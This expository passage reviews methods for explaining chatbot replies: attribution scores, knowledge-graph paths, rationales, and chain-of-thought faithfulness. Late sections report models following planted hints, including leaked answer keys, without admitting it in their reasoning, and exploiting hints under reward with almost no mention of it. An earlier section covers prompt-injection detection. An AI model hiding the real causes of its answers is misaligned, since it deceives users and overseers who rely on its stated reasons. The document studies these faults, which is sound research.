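
Each input word can arrive before or after the other, so its score is the average of two changes, here in natural logarithms:

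"8:15": ½ × [ln(0.04/0.02) + ln(0.40/0.10)] = ½ × (0.69 + 1.39) ≈ 1.04

"bicycle": ½ × [ln(0.10/0.02) + ln(0.40/0.04)] = ½ × (1.61 + 2.30) ≈ 1.96

The scores sum to 3.00, which is ln(0.40/0.02). Converted back from logarithms, "8:15" multiplied the probability by about 2.8 and "bicycle" by about 7.1, which together account for the twentyfold increase from 0.02 to 0.40. Because each word gets only one score, the scores do not show that "8:15" doubled the probability on its own but quadrupled it when "bicycle" was present.

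Tuan and colleagues argue that explanations of replies should have three properties:

- **Unbiased approximation:** all the scores for a reply sum to approximately log P(y | x) − log P(y), the total effect of the input on the reply's log-probability.
- **Consistency:** if adding an input word always changes one reply word more than another, its score is higher for the reply word that changes more.
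- **Cause identification:** if adding one input word always raises the probability of a reply word more than adding another does, the more effective input word gets the higher score.

They offer proofs that LERG has all three properties. They say that the ordinary Shapley value lacks the first, and that LIME has only the third, provided it finds the best-fitting scores. Consistency and cause identification apply only if one effect is larger in every altered version of the input. In the many cases where a word matters more in some contexts and less in others, neither property determines which score should be higher. The sum is also less exact in practice, because the researchers removed at most half the input at once to avoid very unnatural messages.

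### How well LERG worked

The researchers tested LERG on two GPT-based chatbots that they had trained further on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. They measured the models' uncertainty by perplexity. A perplexity of 12 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely words.

The necessity test removed the highest-scoring input words and measured how much the perplexity of the reply rose. A good explanation should cause a large rise, because it has identified words that the model needs. LERG_S did 12.8% better than a simplified Shapley method, and LERG_L did 2.2% better than LIME. The sufficiency test kept only the highest-scoring words, which should leave perplexity low. LERG_S and LERG_L beat the same two methods by 5.1% and 3.4%, respectively. Removing some of the lowest-scoring words even brought perplexity below its level for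 the full input, so those words had made the human reply harder to predict.

In the human test, annotators on Mechanical Turk saw only the top fifth of the words in a message and chose the matching reply from four options. In an example from the instructions, "What would the roses cost me?" was shortened to "roses cost", and the correct reply was "They are only $20 a dozen." Three people judged each of 200 conversations for every method.

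| Method that chose the words | Correct replies (%) | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| LERG_S | 56.03 | 3.35 |
| Simplified Shapley | 53.65 | 3.20 |
| LERG_L | 47.97 | 3.24 |
| LIME | 46.37 | 3.26 |
| Gradient | 42.52 | 2.97 |
| Random words | 36.15 | 3.00 |
| Attention | 34.75 | 2.81 |

Attention did no better than random words. LERG_S did best, but it beat the simplified Shapley method by only 2.4 percentage points, or 4.4% in relative terms. With 600 judgements for each method, the standard error of this difference would be about 2.9 points if the judgements were independent, so the difference could be due to chance. LERG_S's lead of nearly ten points over LIME is more convincing.

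The annotators' success is less clear evidence about the model, because their task was to pick the reply a person had written, not to predict what the chatbot would say. They could succeed whenever the visible words conveyed the message's topic, as "roses cost" does. The test therefore shows that LERG_S picks out informative words, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The necessity and sufficiency tests are better evidence of faithfulness because they measure the model's own probabilities.

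All three tests also concern the human reply, because LERG explains that reply's probability. A developer could put the chatbot's own reply into the formula instead, but the published tests do not show how well the scores would work then.

### When the history hardly matters

Perturbation can also show that a chatbot made little use of the conversation. *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues, 2019) altered the conversation history in ten ways and measured how much the perplexity of the next human reply increased. It used four collections of conversations, from casual chat to restaurant bookings. The table gives some of the increases for DailyDialog, where the models started from perplexities of about 29.

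| Change to the history | Recurrent network with attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last message | 4.76 | 3.28 |
| Shuffle the messages | 2.54 | 0.82 |
| Remove all nouns | 2.22 | 2.60 |
| Shuffle the words in every message | 2.82 | 0.15 |
| Reverse the words in every message | 3.29 | 0.26 |

Putting the words in random order hardly affected the transformer, so it was probably treating each message as an unordered collection of words. The recurrent network was affected more, but even severe changes to the text sometimes made no difference to its reply. In one conversation, a customer who wants a silk coat asks a shop assistant where to find Chinese-style clothing, and the assistant shows her some. The network continued with "How much is it?" whether the words were in order or scrambled.

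Highlighting can mislead users. A user who sees "silk coat" highlighted will assume that the chatbot read the sentence as a person would. Scores for each word cannot correct that impression, because they show which words mattered but not whether the grammar around them did.

The effect depended on the task. In artificial restaurant bookings, where each step follows from the one before, shuffling the messages raised the recurrent network's perplexity from about 1 to about 42, but the transformer's by only 0.38. Both kinds of model had just two layers, tiny by current standards, so the figures are weak evidence about today's chatbots. The method has remained useful, though. *Learning from Perturbations* (2021), for instance, used altered histories in training to encourage dialogue models to make more use of earlier messages.

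### Attribution for language models

A language model may receive several documents along with the user's question, and removing one word at a time from all of them would take too long. ContextCite, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, scores whole sentences instead. It also explains the reply the model gave, or any statement in it that the user selects.

The method makes copies of the documents and removes about half of the sentences from each at random. For each copy, it computes the probability p that the model would have written the same statement. It converts p to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suits a formula that adds up the sentences' scores. It then fits this formula with LASSO, a statistical technique that sets most scores to zero. This is reasonable because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32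 copies were enough to score 98 sentences, while removing the sentences one by one would have taken 98 runs.

Random removal also handles repetition better. Suppose two of the railway's web pages both state the ban on bicycles. Deleting either page changes nothing, because the other still contains the rule, so a leave-one-out method scores both near zero. ContextCite removes both pages in about a quarter of the copies. The refusal becomes less likely in those copies, so ContextCite divides the credit between the two pages.

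Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite's scores on two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries. Removing the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest lowered the probability of the reply more than removing sentences chosen by attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. The scores also predicted the effect of removing random groups of sentences.

Llama-3-8B became better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it was given only the sentences that ContextCite scored highest. ContextCite also found prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the model's answer. It ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential text more than 95% of the time. Here, finding the text that caused a reply is more useful than finding text that supports it, because the hidden instruction is not evidence for anything.

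An explanation may correctly predict the effect of removing text and still not be faithful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds the condition that the model must have been trained on the kind of altered input that the method uses. Otherwise, the output may change because the input differs from the training data rather than because a particular fact is missing. ContextCite should have less of this problem than LERG, because deleting whole sentences leaves more natural text than deleting single words. However, most language models have not been trained on documents with random gaps.

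### What a low score means

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a source contributive if it led the model to write a statement and corroborative if it supports the statement. A source can be corroborative without being contributive. The citations many chatbots display are meant to be corroborative. ContextCite looks for contributive sources, so it can find a sentence that the model misread, which a search for supporting sources would miss.

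A passage can support a model's answer without affecting it if the model already knows the fact from its training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a manual that describes a function in an older version of a programming library. The model might have given the same answer without the passage, in which case the passage gets a low score and looks irrelevant even though it supports the answer.

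To test this, Trinh and colleagues trained three models further on a set of cybersecurity documents, so the researchers knew what the models had newly learned. They then asked the models questions with six passages, three related to those documents and three from material outside this training. They compared how ContextCite and three other methods ranked the passages before and after the extra training. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56. Some of the instability may come from the methods themselves, since ContextCite chooses at random which text to delete.

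The researchers also adapted the methods to detect whether a passage contained information that was new to the model. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The methods were not designed for this task, so the result is mainly a warning against using their scores this way.

Trinh and colleagues regard the changed rankings as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same fact. Under ContextCite's definition, however, the low score can be correct, because the passage did not cause a statement that the model would have written without it. The right view depends on what the user needs. Someone checking an answer needs the supporting passage, whether or not the model had already learned the fact, while an engineer investigating why the chatbot ignored a new timetable needs the cause. A low score alone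 does not show whether a passage was irrelevant or redundant.

### Tracing a reply through earlier replies

In a long conversation, a chatbot often relies on its own earlier messages, which are based on something the user wrote or a record the chatbot looked up. A method that scores the whole conversation once tends to attribute the reply to the chatbot's most recent summary without tracing that summary back to its source.

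*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) illustrates this with an airline chatbot that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". Scoring the conversation once gives the highest score to a confirmation that the booking is cancelled, which doesn't mention insurance. The statement actually rests on an earlier message, in which the chatbot combined the customer's health reason with an insurance entry in the booking record and decided that the customer was eligible.

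Tokengeist finds such chains by repeating the attribution. It starts from a statement, scores all earlier messages and keeps the top three. The search stops at a user message. If a message came from the chatbot, the program explains it in the same way. If it is a database result, the program goes to the chatbot message that made the query and looks for the source of the details in that message. The output is a diagram of which messages depend on which.

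Tang and colleagues tested this on 685 conversations in which chatbots used tools such as booking systems. The methods found 11% to 38% of the original sources with single scoring and 82% to 94% with repeated scoring. Plain averaged attention worked well as the basic scoring method, often about as well as AT2. Attention may be better suited to identifying which recent message a statement draws on than to finding a distant origin in one step. Finding the exact words within a message was much harder, and scores stayed below 50 out of 100.

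These results show that Tokengeist finds sensible sources, but they are weaker evidence that it reports what happened inside the model. The reference answers describe where information appears to come from in the transcript. Language models produced them, and people checked a sample and settled a few disagreements. For about five-sixths of the test statements, GPT-4.1 had written the conversation but a smaller model supplied the attention weights, so the weights could not show how GPT-4.1 had reached its statements. A simple comparison of meanings, which uses no model's attention, found over three-quarters of the original sources once the researchers repeated it in the same way. The researchers got similar results when a model traced conversations it had written itself, but they still judged those results against the transcript.

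A related method applies the idea within a single answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces the influence of the input through text the model has already generated, such as the steps of a calculation. The researchers tested the method by altering the input, which is a more direct test of faithfulness. It beat one-step scoring in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets, by 11% on average, and by 16% on mathematics problems.

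### Cost and tests with people

ContextCite needs at least 32 extra runs of the model to explain one statement well, though each run only computes the probability of existing text. AT2 avoids these runs once someone has trained it for that model. Tokengeist with plain attention needs one pass for each chatbot message it traces, so a long conversation takes longer to explain. The extra computation is acceptable for an engineer investigating a complaint, but it becomes substantial if a company wants to explain every reply to every customer.

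Attention and AT2 require access to a model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI do not give to outsiders. ContextCite requires the probability of a given reply, which a public chatbot does not display. Users of such a chatbot depend on the company for an explanation, or on another model's reading of the transcript.

Most of the evaluations compare scores with the model's behaviour or with reference answers, without testing whether a reader makes better judgements. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied people, using only tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance. This gave attention the best chance of being useful, but they still concluded that explanations based on it were unsuitable for increasing people's trust in a model and reliance on it. Greater trust is not always desirable, so it remains open whether such explanations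 help people notice errors.

Tang and colleagues warn that users may trust a displayed source too much, because showing where a statement came from does not prove it is true. In the airline case, the chatbot could have misread the insurance entry. A correct trace would lead the customer to that entry, but she would still have to read the policy's terms to find out whether she will get her money back.

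## Can a path through a knowledge graph explain an answer?

Attribution scores show which text mattered, but not how a chatbot got from one fact to the next. Some dialogue systems answer from a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as two entities joined by a named relation, such as (the 9:40, terminates at, Harwick). If the system finds its answer by following these relations, the developer can display the path as an explanation.

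### How a program walks the graph

Suppose the traveller asks, "Where can I hire a bicycle at the other end of the 9:40?" The program finds the entity she named, the 9:40, and looks up the relations that lead out of it. It scores each possible step against the conversation so far, takes the one with the highest score and repeats this from there. When it stops, it puts the last entity it reached into the reply.

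Moon, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *OpenDialKG*, built a graph walker that represents entities and relations as vectors. In simplified form, the score for following relation r to entity e is

score(r, e) = c · r + h · e

Here h summarises the dialogue and the steps so far, and c is a sum of relation vectors weighted by attention. The first product measures how well the relation fits, and the second how well the entity fits. With invented scores, the traveller's question might go like this:

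| Step | Relation | Leads to | Relation fit | Entity fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from the 9:40 | terminates at | Harwick | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| | calls at | Marden | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| | operated by | Coastline Rail | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2, from Harwick | has bicycle hire | Quay Cycles | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| | has bicycle hire | Harbour Bikes | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| | has car park | North Car Park | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

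The chatbot recommends Quay Cycles and can show the path as its explanation:

the 9:40 → terminates at → Harwick → has bicycle hire → Quay Cycles

The traveller can check both facts. If the train now terminates at Marden, the railway can also use the path to find the entry to correct. But the path does not explain why the chatbot chose Quay Cycles over Harbour Bikes, because the same relations lead to both. That choice was based on the entity scores, which the path does not include.

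The same thing happened in one of Moon and colleagues' test conversations, about the novelist Lauren Oliver. After one speaker praised *Vanishing Girls*, the other went from that book to its author and then to *Requiem*. The walker followed the same two relations but arrived at *Annabel*, and "by the same author" would explain either book equally well.

### From single paths to trees

To train the walker, Moon and colleagues collected 15,673 conversations about films, books, sport and music. Pairs of crowd workers chatted while choosing facts to mention from a graph of about 1.2 million, so each conversation came with the paths they had chosen.

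The walker's first choice matched the entity the person mentioned next in 13.2% of test cases, compared with 3.2% for the best earlier system. These figures are low partly because many other entities would have suited the conversation. A version given only the entities just mentioned, without the surrounding text, still reached 10.7%, so the wording of the conversation added little. A user who sees a sensible path may still assume the system used everything they wrote.

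Moon and colleagues also showed people 250 partial conversations and asked which paths would continue them most naturally. Three raters judged each conversation. The walker had produced 38.6% of their first choices, and the next-best system 31.5%. These ratings measure whether a path is a good topic to raise, not whether it explains a reply. There was no reply to explain, since the walker outputs an entity and a path but writes no sentences.

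Jung and colleagues' AttnIO (2020) changed how the system scores the graph. *Generative Subgraph Retrieval for Knowledge Graph-Grounded Dialog Generation* (2024), which used both systems as baselines, describes AttnIO as combining incoming and outgoing attention, meaning that the weights govern both what an entity receives from its neighbours and what it passes on. The doubts about attention weights as explanations apply here too. *Towards Large-Scale Interpretable Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Dialogue Systems* (2022) added sentence generation, which the earlier systems lacked. Its system, DiffKG, predicts which relations to follow, then writes a reply using the entities it reaches.

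*CR-Walker* (Ma, Takanobu and Huang, 2020) uses a similar approach to recommend films. The program first decides whether to recommend something, ask a question or chat. For a recommendation, it selects attributes such as "comedy" and "action", then films. It can keep several entities at each step, so the result is a tree that may contain more than one reason for a film. The program converts the tree to text and passes it, with the user's message, to the language model GPT-2, which writes the reply.

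On ReDial, a collection of conversations about films, CR-Walker's first choice was right 3.7% of the time. Without the intermediate step through attributes, this fell to 2.9%. On a second collection, GoRecDial, the system had to choose among only five films and was right 81.1% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the best earlier system. Ma and colleagues observed that the films' vectors made this choice so easy that the system could recommend well even without the user's messages. In such a case, an explanation that cites the user's love of comedy may give a reason that didn't affect the recommendation.

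Crowd workers rated replies to 300 messages on a three-point scale. CR-Walker scored 2.33 for informativeness and 2.22 for engaging users in finding a film, slightly higher than human-written replies (2.18 and 2.10). GPT-2 on its own scored 2.05 and 1.98, higher than all the earlier recommenders, even though it had no way to select a film. Fluent writing evidently raises these ratings. The raters did not judge the explanations separately.

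### Shrinking the graph until the evidence is readable

A path works best when the answer follows from a few stored facts, but many questions also need text or tables. *Explainable Conversational Question Answering over Heterogeneous Sources via Iterative Graph Neural Networks* (Christmann, Saha Roy and Weikum, 2023) presents EXPLAIGNN, which combines stored facts, text and tables and displays a short list of evidence instead of a path.

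In one of their examples, a user asks about the novel *Angels and Demons* and its main character, then continues, "who played him in the films?" EXPLAIGNN works in four stages:

1. It rewrites the question so that it makes sense on its own, naming the book, the character Robert Langdon, the relation and the expected type of answer (a human). It prefers a version that adds no words from outside the conversation, apart from the type. This prevents the system from inserting an unrelated actor, for example.
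2. It retrieves up to 500 snippets from the Wikidata knowledge graph and from Wikipedia's text, tables and infoboxes.
3. It builds a graph that links each snippet to the entities it mentions. A graph neural network, which updates each item using information from its neighbours, scores the snippets for relevance. The system keeps the best 100, scores them again and keeps 20.
4. It chooses the answer, Tom Hanks, from the entities that remain.

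EXPLAIGNN's first answer was right for 40.6% of the test questions, compared with 34.3% for the best previous system, when both were given the correct answers to the earlier questions in each conversation. When they had to rely on their own earlier answers, the figures fell to 33.9% and 27.9%. The right answer was missing from EXPLAIGNN's initial graph in 54% of its errors, and the system discarded it while shrinking the graph in only 8%.

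Twenty snippets are a lot to read. Using five instead made the explanation much shorter and lowered accuracy modestly, from 44.2% to 41.9% on the questions used for development.

### Could people judge the answers?

Christmann and colleagues tested the explanations on Mechanical Turk with 1,200 answers, half of them wrong. Participants saw the conversation, the system's answer, its rewritten question and five snippets. They had to decide whether the answer was correct without searching the web, say whether they were certain, and give a reason.

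The researchers excluded judgements that depended on prior knowledge or common sense, and cases where the participant found the question unclear. Of the remaining 771 judgements, 76.1% were right.

| | Right about the answer | Wrong about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 63.2% | 16.6% |
| Uncertain | 12.9% | 7.3% |

Participants were right in 79% of the cases where they felt certain and 64% of the cases where they did not, so their confidence was somewhat informative about their accuracy. In one of every six judgements, they felt certain but were wrong.

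In one case, the system wrongly answered that Allison Janney played Christy Plunkett. Two snippets stated that she had played Bonnie Plunkett, and the participant confidently rejected the answer. Another question was about the footballer Rivaldo's club in 1999. No snippet covered that year, and the participant was uncertain. This uncertainty is also useful, because the user then knows to look elsewhere.

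Christmann and colleagues say the study proves that the explanations are useful, but no group judged the same answers without explanations. People might have spotted some errors from the conversation alone, such as answers of the wrong type. The published table combines accepting wrong answers with rejecting right ones, so it does not give a rate of overreliance. The exclusions may also have changed the balance of right and wrong answers, which makes 50% an uncertain benchmark for guessing. Still, the study measures whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones, which is the skill that matters, whereas the raters of OpenDialKG and CR-Walker judged only the quality of the conversation.

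### Does the path determine the answer?

When a system answers only by walking the graph, the path it displays is faithful in a limited sense, because the answer is wherever the path ends and a different step might have led to a different answer. EXPLAIGNN offers a similar guarantee when it displays every remaining snippet, because its final step uses no other evidence. Neither display explains why the system chose that path or discarded the other snippets.

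CR-Walker provides a weaker guarantee. It can recommend any film, including one with no link to the attributes in the tree. GPT-2 then receives the tree as text but is not forced to follow it. It probably learned to follow the tree in training, where the trees came from entities in the human replies, but Ma and colleagues do not report how often the generated replies matched the trees. Their knowledge score only compares the kinds of information mentioned, such as genre, with those in the human reply.

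Other models use the graph as one input alongside the text, then display the paths that received the most attention. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested whether such models need a meaningful graph. They trained each model normally, then altered the whole graph without retraining it. The table shows results for a model that answers multiple-choice questions and another that recommends films. AUC measures how well the second model ranks films, where 50 is chance.

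| Graph | OpenBookQA (% correct) | CommonsenseQA (% correct) | MovieLens films (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.00 | 57.21 | 97.46 |
| Relations swapped at random | 67.30 | 53.42 | 97.46 |
| Links rewired to other entities | 67.00 | 52.22 | 93.42 |
| All but ten links deleted | 67.60 | 51.00 | 90.22 |
| Relations replaced by a trained program | 67.70 | 55.52 | 97.25 |
| Model without a graph | 62.00 | 53.41 | 91.30 |

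On OpenBookQA, the model with a graph scored six points higher than the model without one, and it kept nearly all of this advantage after the researchers deleted almost every link. Even when they replaced the graph's entire contribution with zeros, it scored 66.40%, so most of the advantage cannot have come from following the facts in the displayed paths. The film recommender did depend on the links, but swapping the names of the relations made no difference. An explanation such as "same director" would be misleading if the model treated "same director" and "same language" alike.

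CommonsenseQA is a partial exception. Simple scrambling removed the graph's whole benefit there, so the model was using some of the graph's content. But more than half of the benefit remained with the last method in the table, a program trained to make the relations implausible while preserving accuracy.

Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate the question-answering model's highest-scoring paths for 30 questions it had answered correctly. The original paths scored about 0.36 out of 1 for making sense and only 0.08 to 0.11 for relevance to the question and answer. The raters agreed with each other only slightly. They also saw paths for the wrong answer options, which may have lowered the relevance scores. Even so, the paths were neither faithful nor very plausible.

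None of these models held conversations, and all are old. Scrambling the graph would probably have a larger effect on a model that has to follow the graph's links to reach an answer. The results apply more directly to systems that can also get the answer from another source, as a language model can from its training.

### Giving the path to a language model

Many recent systems retrieve paths and put them in the language model's prompt. *Reliable Reasoning Path* (2025) ranks the paths by importance and instructs the model to derive its answer from them. *Reasoning in Action* (2026) does something similar for multi-turn conversations, looking for knowledge that fits the dialogue's logic as well as its topic. *SEAL* (2025) also addresses conversational questions over knowledge graphs.

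Telling a model to use a path does not guarantee that it will. If the railway's chatbot receives the path to Quay Cycles, it may name the shop because of the path or because the shop was in its training data. It may also add that the shop is open until eight, which is not in the path. The displayed path would look the same in all these cases.

*KG-TRACES* (2025) addresses part of this problem by having the model label each claim as coming from the graph or as its own inference. The supplied paths supported 81.0% of the claims labelled as coming from the graph, so the labels are informative but imperfect. Even when the paths supported a claim, the check does not show that the model used them to produce it.

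*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) gives an example of an answer that depends only partly on the graph. A user asks for American directors who have worked with a winner of the Oscar for best actor. A typical system follows the graph from the award to the actors and on to the directors, then relies on the language model's memory to pick out the Americans. The model may wrongly include Tom Hooper, who is British. The path from the Oscar to Hooper would be correct, but it would not show that the error came from the model's memory.

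Such systems also discard entities to save time. In the same example, a system that keeps three of the 97 winning actors misses every director who worked only with the other 94. Users cannot tell from a displayed path that these answers are missing.

Liu and colleagues' system, CCoR, searches for sequences of relations and keeps the actors it finds along the way. It then follows a second sequence to check each director's nationality in the graph. If the main search fails, it uses the language model's memory instead. The researchers therefore record whether each answer came fully from the graph, partly from it or entirely from memory, and combine these records into a "Knowledge-Grounded Rate". They report better accuracy and grounding than earlier methods on four sets of standalone questions. A chatbot could show users the same record, so they would know when no path supported an answer.

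Two other projects directly test what caused an answer by changing the retrieved data. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) alters entities and links in the retrieved path to find which ones matter to the answer. *XGRAG* (2026) removes or replaces parts of the retrieved graph, generates a new answer each time and measures how much its meaning differs from the original. If the railway's engineers deleted the link between Harwick and Quay Cycles and the chatbot still recommended the shop, the link would not be necessary for the answer. It could still be good evidence, as could text with a low ContextCite score.

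The test is harder to apply in a conversation. If the chatbot mentioned Quay Cycles two messages ago, it can copy the name from that reply even after the engineers have deleted the link. They would have to remove that mention too, or rerun the conversation from the point where the fact first appeared. They would also need to repeat the unaltered run several times, because a chatbot that chooses its words at random may change its answer even when the graph hasn't changed.

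## Are the reasons a chatbot gives its real reasons?

After the chatbot refused her the 8:15, the traveller could have asked it why. A language model will answer in ordinary language, and researchers call such an answer a rationale. Rationales are much easier to read than attribution scores or paths through a graph. But a graph walker's path determines its answer, whereas a language model can write a sensible reason for a reply regardless of what produced the reply.

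### Reasons learned from people

Some early systems were not designed to give faithful explanations. *Rationalization* (2017) proposed explaining a program's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior", by translating the program's internal data into English. In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues developed the idea using Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog must cross a road and a river. Sixty people played the game and explained each move aloud while it paused. The researchers used the resulting explanations, more than 2,000 in all, to train a neural network to explain any move. One version of the network was given only the squares around the frog and produced short reasons, for example that cars blocked the way ahead. Another was given the whole board and produced longer, more forward-looking reasons.

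In one user study, 128 people rated the generated rationales above randomly chosen ones but below the best human ones. In a second study of 65 people, 48 said the whole-board version gave them more confidence in the player's ability, and 15 chose the other version.

Ehsan and colleagues state that rationales need not reveal how a program decided. Their studies could not have tested this, because human players made the moves that people watched. The preference for the whole-board version is also a reason for caution, because the researchers had found that a program could learn to play well from the squares around the frog alone. If such a program had made the moves, the rationales people preferred could have cited cars and logs outside its input.

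### Reasons written before the reply

A rationale is more likely to be a real reason if the model writes it before replying and then uses it. *Dialogue Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Commonsense-aware Conversational Agents* (Chae, Song and colleagues, 2023) presents DOCTOR, a program that writes reasoning steps for a chatbot as three questions with answers. In one training conversation, Viggo thanks Yovani for picking up a forgotten coffee mug. The questions cover what Yovani did, how Viggo reacted and what Yovani might want to convey, and Yovani's next message begins "Any time".

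ChatGPT wrote the steps for about 10,000 conversations, and the researchers used two filters to discard a quarter of them. One filter removed steps that resembled those ChatGPT wrote when given only the last message, since these ignored the rest of the conversation. The other removed steps if adding them lowered the probability a dialogue model assigned to the real next reply by 5% or more. The researchers then trained DOCTOR, a much smaller model, on the rest.

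A chatbot receives DOCTOR's steps along with the conversation. Judges found ChatGPT's replies more natural with the steps than without them in 67% of comparisons, and more specific in 58%. The differences in consistency and engagement were not significant. Replies were also more natural with DOCTOR's steps than with steps ChatGPT wrote itself. *Leveraging Explicit Reasoning for Inference Integration in Commonsense-Augmented Dialogue Models* (2024) describes a later system that used another source of inferences. Evaluators strongly preferred its replies to DOCTOR's.

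These results show that the steps affect replies in general, but not that a particular reply depends on its steps, because a chatbot could write "Any time" from a learned pattern without using them. ChatGPT also had the real reply when it wrote the training examples, so it was producing reasons to fit that reply. DOCTOR writes its steps before the reply exists, but it learned to do so from these justifications. The judges rated some of the justifications for "faithfulness", but they could compare the text only with the conversation, not with anything inside a model.

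### Three kinds of text a user may see

Current reasoning models write out their own steps in a reasoning trace, which many researchers call a chain of thought. A chatbot may show users this trace, a summary of it, or an explanation written after the answer. The examples in the table are invented.

| Text | How it comes about | What the traveller might read |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | The model generates it before the answer | "She has a bicycle, so check the rush-hour rule. The 8:15 isn't in this timetable. Is the timetable current?" |
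| Summary | A model condenses the trace | "Checked the bicycle rules and the timetable." |
| Later explanation | A model writes it once the answer exists | "You can't take a bicycle before nine." |

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of a model's reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) warns that a summary can drop hesitation and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. In the railway example, the summary leaves out the doubt about the timetable, which is the most useful part for an engineer, and the later explanation doesn't mention the timetable at all.

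Most measurements of faithfulness use raw traces. They provide little evidence about the text that users of the best-known chatbots read, which may omit parts of the trace or add to it.

### The hint test

To check whether a trace leaves out a real reason, researchers need to know one of the real reasons in advance. The usual solution is to plant one:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
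2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases mention the hint.

*CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model otherwise gets right and adds hints that point to wrong answers. If the model then switches to the wrong answer, the hint is a more likely cause than the model's own confusion.

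Suppose a model answers 400 multiple-choice questions correctly. When the researchers add the hint, it keeps the right answer 270 times, switches to B 120 times and switches to some other wrong answer 10 times. In 84 of those 120 switches to B, the trace mentions the professor. In the other 36, the trace gives other reasons for B. The model's score is 84/120, or 70%.

The hint may not have caused all 36 of the switches whose traces don't mention it, because a model that chooses its words partly at random can change its answer without any hint. The researchers can check this by asking the 400 questions again without the hint. If 12 answers change to B this time, the hint may have caused only 108 of the 120 switches, and the corrected score is 84/108, or 78%. The score also doesn't show how common the problem is across all the questions. The 36 traces that don't mention the hint are 30% of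 the switches but only 9% of the 400 questions.

### How often traces mention the hint

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The five kinds that added text to the question led the models to switch answers 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, found an acknowledgment of relying on the hint in the traces for 69.7% of these switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it.

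The results depended heavily on the kind of hint and the method of counting. Young also used a keyword search, and a panel of three other models decided the cases where the search found nothing.

| What the hint claimed about the wrong answer | Claude as judge (%) | Keyword search and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9 | 97.3 |
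| Data attached to the question list it as correct | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. This difference probably explains most of the gap in the second row. Nearly every trace mentions the professor, but only about half give the professor's view as a reason for the answer. The rest may mention the opinion and then argue for B as though on its merits, which a reader could easily take for independent agreement.

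Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, applied this distinction in their test. They counted a trace only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer. The cues were users' preferences, such as conservative or liberal politics, in questions like how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The preference appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as a search of the user's emails. Some cues stated the preference outright, and others required the model to infer it from raw messages or browsing history.

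All 15 open-weight models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool rather than a message, and also when they had to infer the preference. Among all the answers analysed, the share that followed the preference without recording the decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools than for messages. Asking the models to name their sources and explain how each one shaped the answer reduced this gap in seven models and widened it in four.

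This matters for chatbots that search documents or remember earlier conversations, because much of what shapes their replies never appears in the user's message. But the figures are less certain than those of the hint test, since some answers could have matched the preferred side by chance. Gema and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only cases in which the model had taken no firm side without the cue.

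These rates are higher than those that first drew attention to the problem. As Young recounts, Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023 with reasoning puzzles. They arranged the prompt's worked examples so that the correct answers followed a positional pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. The models followed these cues but left them out of their stated reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

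The difference does not show progress. Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more generous, and the model may have changed since. The rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

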